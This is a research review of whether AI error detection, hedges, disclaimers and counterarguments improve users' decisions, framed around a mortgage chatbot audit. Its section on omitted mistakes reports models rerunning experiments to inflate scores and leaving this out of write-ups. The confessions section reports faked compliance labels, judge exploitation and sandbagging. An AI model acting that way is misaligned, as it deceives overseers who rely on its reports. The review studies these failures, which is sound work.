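Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, so the models could already correct many of these errors. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which Tsui attributes partly to training data that contains many corrections. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. When they inserted an error early in the working, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved 89.3% of a set of school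 maths problems, down from 96.4%. A small model, Nemo 12B, fell from 87.7% to 9.3%.

Inserted errors are probably easier for a model to find than natural ones, because the model would not have made them itself. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, and changing the apparent author helped very little with them.

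Models also struggle to detect errors that cause no visible failure. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were using software tools, such as email or calendar programs. When a model invented a tool or entered the wrong details, it often got an error message, and Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o scored between about 80% and 98% at recognising these mistakes. When the model chose a real but unsuitable tool, everything seemed to work, and the scores were 10% and 23%. These models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. But bad advice, such as a mistaken recommendation to fix a mortgage rate, still resembles the second case because it produces no error message.

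Huang and colleagues also observed the opposite failure, in which weaker models flagged correct steps as errors. In an audit, such flags would raise the false-alarm rate. A company that simply tells its model to look harder for mistakes may get more false alarms.

More capable models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a result by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors were deeper. If that holds generally, improving models raises the break-even ratio and leaves the errors that models are worst at finding.

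### Mistakes that models leave out of their reports

A model may recognise a mistake and still not mention it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training models. Neither came close to a recent human method, and both then reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely.

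The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or already existed.

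Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so someone checking them sentence by sentence might have approved them. An auditor would have to compare the text with the record of the work to find the missing caveats. One task and two models can't show how common such omissions are, but they show that a current flagship model can omit a weakness it has already identified.

The tendency to admit failure can also change without anyone intending it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times with the same method on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failures, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 resulting versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

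Chance events late in training were enough to cause much of this spread. In the most extreme case, ten training runs continued from the same halfway point ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. The main experiments used very small models, but admission rates also varied widely across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model. When a model didn't admit an error, it may have missed the error, or detected it and not reported it.

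The bank's audit therefore applies only to the version it tested. An update could remove most of the chatbot's useful caveats without changing its accuracy. Feng and colleagues made the admissions more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles, but this made the smallest models somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

### OpenAI's confessions

Developers can also reward admissions directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which works as follows:

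1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message then asks it for a "confession", a separate report on that answer.
3. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty. The score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

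The separation is meant to remove the model's reason to hide a fault. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't do this, but it put "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as if it had. In its confession, it reported that it had not complied.

OpenAI also trained the model with a judge that was easy to fool. The answers increasingly exploited the judge's weaknesses, while the confessions became more accurate. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened because an honest report is usually an easier way to earn the reward than a convincing lie. A model that has cheated can easily produce the evidence, and a judge can easily check it.

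In the best-known result, from OpenAI, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess averaged 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. That is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour. If the unconfessed share on one test was 4.4%, the model would have confessed to about 91% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the responses, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says that the model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves, but its announcement gives no average for the share of misbehaviour confessed, which is the equivalent of recall.

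In a follow-up with a newer version of the method, Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after the training. The training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results worsened on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the failures on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not give its motive.

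A confession is mainly a tool for developers, and it reports whether the model followed instructions. It is not quite a failure analysis, because a model can follow instructions and still give bad advice. The list of uncertainties comes closest to what a mortgage buyer would need.

The method also can't reveal an error that the model does not recognise. Suppose the chatbot has learned, wrongly, that the bank charges nothing for leaving a fixed rate early. It recommends the fixed rate to a buyer who may move, and in its confession it honestly reports that the advice is sound. An adviser who has read the bank's list of charges would catch the error at once. More honesty training would not help, because the judge rewards a faithful account of what the model did and doesn't need the right answer to do so. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because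 the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

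## What hedges and disclaimers do to users' choices

The bank's audit shows where the chatbot's caveats appear, but not what customers do when they read one. To find that out, researchers have to compare people's choices with and without the caveat. Most such experiments use a few words of doubt or a fixed reminder to check the answer, so their results apply directly to hedges and generic disclaimers but only indirectly to longer failure analyses.

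### Early experiments with hedged answers

The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an AI's trivia answers 4% of the time when the answers opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". A hedge as strong as the first can discourage people from relying on a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

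*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 Americans, who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up in any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

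One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% (without seeing it) | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
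| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges produced a statistically significant gain of about nine percentage points, but the gain from impersonal hedges was not significant. People without AI did best, which is not very surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) later described this result differently in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, writing that the hedges reduced confidence and acceptance "without improving accuracy". Both descriptions have some basis. The first-person group was more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. But within the first-person group, people were right on 75.7% of the questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one, which is not a significant difference. So the first-person group did better than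 the no-hedge group on unhedged answers too.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The questions had only two possible answers, so its figures convert directly into acceptance rates. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2% and of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0%. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1% and of wrong answers from 67.2% to 52.0%.

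The hedges seem mainly to have raised people's threshold for accepting any answer, as one would expect of hedges placed at random. Acceptance of wrong answers fell more than acceptance of right ones in both groups, but sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changed in the first-person group (from 1.26 to 1.29) and fell in the impersonal group (from 1.18 to 0.91). By the break-even condition, the first-person hedges would improve decisions only while the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and the impersonal ones only while it is right less than about 57% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the acceptance rates come from statistical models fitted to small parts of the data.

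It is harder to explain why the first-person group also did better on unhedged answers. Perhaps an occasional hedge reminded people that the system could be wrong. People in that group were more likely to say they had searched the web when an answer had a hedge (34.1%) than when it didn't (23.0%). But the three groups with AI didn't differ significantly in their overall use of other sources, and some of the gap may be chance.

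The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed doubt, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges thought it couldn't answer that particular question. A few were more cynical, and one thought the purpose was "to absolve it of responsibility".

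People can't use random hedges to work out which answers to doubt. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues published experiments in which the wording of an explanation depended on the model's internal confidence. The model's default explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of its answers, and they judged accuracy better with the adjusted wording. This result is more hopeful, but it depends on the model's confidence tending to be lower when its answers are wrong.

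### A reminder on every answer

A generic disclaimer can't vary with the model's confidence. In the most direct test of one, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) ended every answer with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". They kept the wording fixed to imitate the notices on real chatbots.

The 400 participants answered two logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had prepared in good and bad versions. Besides the disclaimer, Bo and colleagues tested two alternatives. One highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability, and the other argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows the results on the logic questions when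 a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. The other two reduced acceptance of wrong advice but appeared to reduce acceptance of right advice too. The disclaimer group was also the only one in which people gained significantly less confidence from following wrong advice than right advice.

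This result is the best evidence for a fixed notice, but it is weak. The same sentence appeared under right and wrong advice, so it could improve judgement only by making people read more carefully. Yet of the three altered forms, the disclaimer added the least to the time people spent on the advice. The result had a p-value of 0.04 in an experiment with three interventions and two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't improve the ratio significantly on the bean jars, and final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice.

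A label that varies between answers may still not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. It explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Many carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

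In Warren and colleagues' study, signs of low confidence reduced the average rating of an answer's accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. The reduction did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so people became slightly more doubtful of both. Participants rated the answers but did not have to act on them. Still, the result resembles the threshold shift in Kim and colleagues' data.

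Confidence labels can also be ambiguous. In eight interviews before the experiment, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so there was no need to check it again.

### The puzzle experiment

Poelitz and colleagues compared hedges placed on an AI's actual errors with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which none of the experiments above did. They used recordings of a puzzle game that a person, the Helper, and an AI, the Worker, play together. The Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. The Worker sees 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to place the ones the Helper describes. If the Helper asks for a pink spiral and there are two, the Worker may choose the wrong one. The Helper can't see the mistake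 and has to judge the move from the Worker's message.

The researchers asked 210 British adults to read recorded exchanges from the Helper's side and respond to the Worker's moves. They could accept a move, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The Worker was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and it had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

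- Default message: the Worker's original reply, which was often vague and sometimes just repeated the Helper's words.
- Description: the original reply and a precise description of the piece that the Worker had placed.
- Perfectly placed hedges: the description, with an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. The researchers knew which moves were wrong.
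- Self-generated hedges: the description, with the same expression of doubt wherever the model's own uncertainty was above a fixed level.
- Visible board: the original reply and a view of the Worker's board.

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 85.5 |
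| Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 58.5 |
| Self-generated hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 56.6 |
| Visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 83.3 |

With the default message, people accepted right and wrong moves at nearly the same rate. The description of the move reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points while barely reducing acceptance of right ones, even though it expressed no doubt and the Worker sounded just as confident. A Helper who had asked for a pink spiral and read that the Worker had placed a blue one could see the mistake. A specific caveat may help in the same way, by giving readers something to compare with what they know.

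Perfectly placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points. People who saw them told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a few words of doubt can improve decisions, but the researchers had to know where the errors were to place the hedges.

The self-generated hedges used the same words and did much worse. Compared with the description alone, they lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by more than 18, and discrimination fell by about half.

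Perfectly placed hedges and self-generated ones made the Worker sound about equally unsure and made people about equally cautious. The threshold measure c, where a higher value means more caution, rose from −0.49 with the description alone to −0.14 with perfectly placed hedges and −0.13 with self-generated ones. But sensitivity rose from 0.61 to 0.98 with perfectly placed hedges and fell to 0.25 with self-generated ones. A company that only asked users how confident its chatbot sounded couldn't have distinguished the hedges that improved sensitivity from those that reduced it.

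The difference in discrimination between the two kinds of hedge was statistically significant, but the drop from the description alone to self-generated hedges was not. The experiment therefore shows that poorly placed hedges are worse than well-placed ones, but only suggests that they are worse than no hedges. Another limitation is that participants were judging recordings, and their choices had no effect on the game.

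### Why the self-generated hedges did badly

Poelitz and colleagues placed these hedges by asking GPT-4.1, in a separate step, how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the one the Helper meant. They added a hedge when the model spread its probabilities widely enough across the pieces. Of the 42 moves that received a hedge, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69%. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, which is no better than chance.

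A precision of 69% is still above the 50% that the audit formula requires when both mistakes are equally bad, so the hedges should have helped a little. Instead, the share of appropriate responses was about 54% with the hedges, compared with 56% with the description alone.

Hedges lowered acceptance more on right moves than on wrong ones, whereas the formula assumes that readers react in the same way to every hedge. A hedge lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 16 points, from 57% to 41%, and of right moves by about 37 points, from 87% to 49%. The harm from 13 misplaced hedges was therefore about as large as the benefit from 29 well-placed ones. One possible reason is that the description had already made people suspicious of many wrong moves, while acceptance of the right ones had much further to fall. People also accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than before (62% rather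 than 56%), perhaps because the lack of a hedge reassured them. The groups of moves are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The model's uncertainty reflected some sources of error much better than others. When the researchers replaced the Helper's instructions with vaguer ones, the model made more errors and its uncertainty rose. When they put more lookalike pieces on the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely changed. The model often shifted its confidence from the right piece to a single lookalike instead of splitting it between the two. A mortgage chatbot with this weakness would hedge when a buyer's question was vague, but not when it had confused two similar loans.

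Newer models may place hedges somewhat better. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if GPT-5.5 hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its median, it would hedge on 68% of its wrong moves, but also on 41% of its right ones. In practice, the models rarely expressed doubt. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on 6.2% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

### How accurate an AI can be before hedging does harm

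The acceptance rates make it possible to estimate when each kind of text is worth adding. If both mistakes are equally bad, the break-even condition means that a change helps as long as the AI's accuracy is below

Δb / (Δa + Δb)

where Δa and Δb are again the falls in acceptance of right and wrong advice.

| Change | Fall for right moves (points) | Fall for wrong moves (points) | Helps while the AI is right less than |
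|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a description to the default message | 0.4 | 21.2 | 98% of the time |
| Adding perfectly placed hedges to the description | 4.9 | 20.7 | 81% of the time |
| Adding self-generated hedges to the description | 18.5 | 6.9 | 27% of the time |

The Worker was right about 36% of the time, so the perfectly placed hedges helped and the self-generated ones did slight harm. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, 71% of responses would be appropriate with the description alone. Perfectly placed hedges would raise that share to only about 72%, and self-generated hedges would lower it to 58%.

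These limits assume that people would accept right and wrong moves at the same rates if the AI made more or fewer errors, which is probably untrue. A more accurate AI would need fewer perfectly placed hedges, and people who saw fewer hedges might be less wary of right moves, so the 81% limit may be too low. The fall of 4.9 points for right moves was also not statistically significant. If the true fall is zero, perfectly placed hedges would help at any accuracy below 100%.

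Better placement of hedges would help GPT-5.5, but apparently not enough. Suppose people reacted to each of its hedges as they did to GPT-4.1's, with a fall of 16 points on wrong moves and 37 on right ones. The hedges would do more good than harm only if GPT-5.5 were right less than about 41% of the time, but it chose the right piece in about 67% of the moves it made.

Poorly placed hedges can still be worth adding when accepting a wrong answer is more harmful than rejecting a right one. In the puzzle, a person who rejects a right move may lose only the time it takes to ask a question. At the Worker's actual accuracy, self-generated hedges would be worth adding if accepting a wrong move were more than about 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, it would have to be nearly 11 times as harmful. In the mortgage example the ratio is six to one,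 so hedges like these would still leave the bank's customers worse off.

The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment had much higher limits, 74% and 57%, although they were no better placed. Participants in that experiment could search the web after reading a hedge. People in the puzzle could say they wanted an explanation, but they never received one. A hedge may do less harm when the reader can find out whether the answer is right. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison isn't enough to show that.

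### Hedges in real conversations

Unlike participants in an experiment, ordinary users don't have to respond to every answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined users' replies in 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Each reply was to a chatbot's claim or recommendation that someone could check.

A language model classified each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, challenging if the user disputed the answer, or accepting if the user carried on. It classified 28.7% of the replies as checking or challenging.

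Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without certain kinds of wording. Their ratios measure how much more often users checked or challenged an answer, relative to accepting it, when the wording was present. If users check 20 answers for every 100 they accept when the wording is absent, a ratio of 1.10 means they check 22 for every 100 when it is present.

| Wording in the answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
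|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users checked slightly more when answers contained hedges, and somewhat more when answers suggested verification. The ratios for disclaimers are large, but Biswas and Lin counted any stated limit or condition on an answer as a disclaimer, including text this report would call a specific caveat. We therefore can't tell from these figures what effect a fixed notice has.

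The analysis also can't show that the hedged wording caused users to check the answers. Models probably hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, and users may doubt those answers anyway. The analysis adjusted for conversation topic, answer length, model and other factors, but not for how difficult the question was.

Nobody assessed whether the chatbots' answers were right, so the data can't be used to tell whether users checked the answers that needed it. Much of the checking was also weak, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that made the claim. A user who follows a suggestion to verify by opening the bank's website may then carry on with the conversation. The analysis counts that as accepting, so the true link between these suggestions and checking could be stronger than the ratio of 1.23.

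The measurements are also imprecise. Biswas and Lin found expressions of uncertainty by searching for word patterns. A reviewer read about 20 of the matches and found that 72% were genuine.

The link between hedges and users' replies depended on the task. In requests for technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones (a ratio of 1.08) and challenged them less often (0.86). A user with a broken program may take "this could be a driver problem" as an invitation to investigate. When people were looking for information, they both checked and challenged hedged answers slightly more often.

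An answer's wording only weakly predicted how a particular user would respond. Biswas and Lin predicted users' replies from features of the answer, including its hedges, disclaimers and links, with an AUROC of 0.551, barely above chance. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better, at 0.592.

Much of the variation in checking was between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. Such users may be careful without hedges, and a small average increase in checking doesn't show whether hedges influence the people who would otherwise check nothing.

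## What happens when the model argues against its own answer

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, so readers see a case in favour whether the answer is right or wrong. A counterargument section adds the case against, which could help readers catch errors. But experiments with explanations show that people can be convinced by reasons that support a mistake.

### How explanations help wrong answers

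In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. The researchers prepared its answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

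| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations, participants agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both. Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the quality of the explanation gave them almost no clue whether the answer was right.

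Explanations did not help people catch errors in this experiment, but they did help people answer slightly more questions correctly, because they raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by less than 5. If the same rates held for an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would get about 58% of the questions right with bare answers, 66% with explanations and 69% with explanations and sources.

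Sources did help when Theta was wrong. In those cases, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, though some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one.

Choosing which reasons to show can help people more than showing all of them. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to explain how each detail of a case might support another model's prediction, such as a prediction of someone's income. Showing people these explanations, all at once or one at a time, did not significantly improve their decisions. In a second experiment, an algorithm chose which explanations to show based on how earlier participants had reacted to them. People saw fewer explanations, made more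 accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions.

### Why a visible contradiction can help

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and 73.2% when there was no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

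A contradiction is useful because anyone can spot it by comparing two sentences, without knowing anything about Brazil. It also appeared only in explanations of wrong answers, while fluent paragraphs accompanied both right and wrong ones. In the terms of the bank's audit, contradictions had a precision of 100% and a recall of 25% as signs of a wrong answer.

These figures come from only three questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. The researchers also obtained the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong option was correct, which may have made contradictions more likely. If developers train models to write more consistently without making them more accurate, readers will lose this clue.

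### Showing the arguments for and against

A designer can ask a model to argue both sides instead of waiting for it to contradict itself. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design separates several kinds of help that later studies often combine.

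Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation, and a fourth saw both. The fifth group saw ChatGPT's argument that the claim was true beside its argument that the claim was false, with no overall verdict. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right and when it was wrong.

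| Help shown | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The paired arguments prevented many of the mistakes that the one-sided explanation caused, but they also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Agreement with wrong verdicts fell from 65% to 44%, and agreement with right verdicts fell from 87% to 73%. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76. Like a generic disclaimer, the paired arguments mainly made people less inclined to side with the AI's verdict, which in this case they could not see.

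Under the break-even condition, paired arguments would lead to better decisions than the one-sided explanation only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time, so switching to paired arguments reduced the share of correct judgements from roughly 75% to 69%. The Wikipedia passages gave a higher sensitivity, 0.91, but people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so all of these estimates are rough, and the difference between the passages and the paired arguments was not statistically significant.

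The participants' accounts suggest why the paired arguments did not help more. In about 42% of them, people said they had compared how convincing the two sides were, which works only if the true side is easier to argue. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim only repeated that Torre ranked third, while its argument against gave his correct rank, fifth. A reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which rank to believe.

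In another 27% of the accounts, people noticed that both arguments pointed to the same answer. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true even when the researchers had asked it to argue that the claim was false. This failure was useful because it showed that the model could not make a good case for the other side. A newer model can probably write a decent case for almost anything, which would make paired arguments less informative.

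### Evidence beside the answer

The Wikipedia passages did well in that experiment, and a more recent one suggests that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Two evidence documents were available in the same window as the verdict. For each claim, people chose to use the verdict or do more research.

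One group saw an explanation of why the AI had reached its verdict. A second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, similar to a set of specific caveats, which quoted the passages that had made the AI more or less sure. A third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
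| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The uncertainty explanations may have failed partly because they were hard to follow, and one participant called some of the AI's output "very contradictory". Every group also had the evidence, which may have made up for a poor or missing explanation.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. A counterargument section could have the same effect if readers treat it as a check already done for them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave everyone evidence, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence improved decisions.

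### Counter-explanations for people with high trust

If counterarguments make everyone more cautious, it may be better to show them only to people who are not cautious enough. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this idea with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

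When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore showed some participants a counter-explanation only when their last trust rating was above 8. It kept the recommendation but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For example, it could begin with something like "I believe Bronchitis is the correct diagnosis" and then give another possibility.

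In the high-trust cases, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Because accuracy rose, people were not simply rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong. Participants who saw a counter-explanation with every recommendation benefited less. When the AI was overconfident, the high-trust participants in this group did worse than people who saw no counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

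These experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. A smaller study used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each of two groups. The model attempted each science question ten times and recommended its most common answer. In one group, if the user's trust was above 8 and any attempt had reached the other answer, the user also saw the reasoning from one of those attempts. Overreliance in high-trust cases was 42.4% in that group and 56.4% in the other.

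The method has an advantage over telling a model to write an objection, because it produces a counter-explanation only when the ten attempts disagree, which is a sign of uncertainty. The counter-explanations should therefore target wrong answers better, provided that disagreement is more common on those answers.

The result is weak evidence. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for it. For high-trust users, they report how often people accepted wrong advice but not how often they rejected right advice. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%, but those figures combine the high-trust cases with low-trust cases, in which users saw extra arguments for the recommendation. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause with no added text also reduced overreliance among high-trust users, so slowing people down may account for some of the benefit.

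The method would also be hard to use in a mortgage chatbot, because users don't rate their trust after every answer and may not learn for years whether the advice was good. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, none of their methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting high trust. F1 combines precision and recall, and perfect detection scores 1.

### Devil's advocates in group decisions

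Groups have long used a similar technique, in which one member argues against the majority view. But people argue less convincingly for positions they don't believe, and colleagues may resent them for playing devil's advocate. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so several research teams have used one in this role.

People seem to be more satisfied with their decisions when a model offers counterarguments. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior" member discussed workplace decisions, such as whom to promote. When a model posted a counterargument about every eight messages, average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7. Satisfaction with the process also rose, but people did not feel significantly safer speaking up.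 The options were designed as trade-offs between stability and ambition, and the researchers did not measure whether the groups made better choices.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 24 groups, again found that AI counterarguments improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. In another version, junior members could send objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Junior members then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Like the earlier experiment, this one concerned how people experienced the discussion rather than whether they reached the right decision.

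Accuracy and satisfaction can move in opposite directions. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with help from a prediction model. A devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5 Turbo argued against either the model's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked a few questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

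Only the version that argued against the prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on that prediction. Groups with this version made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

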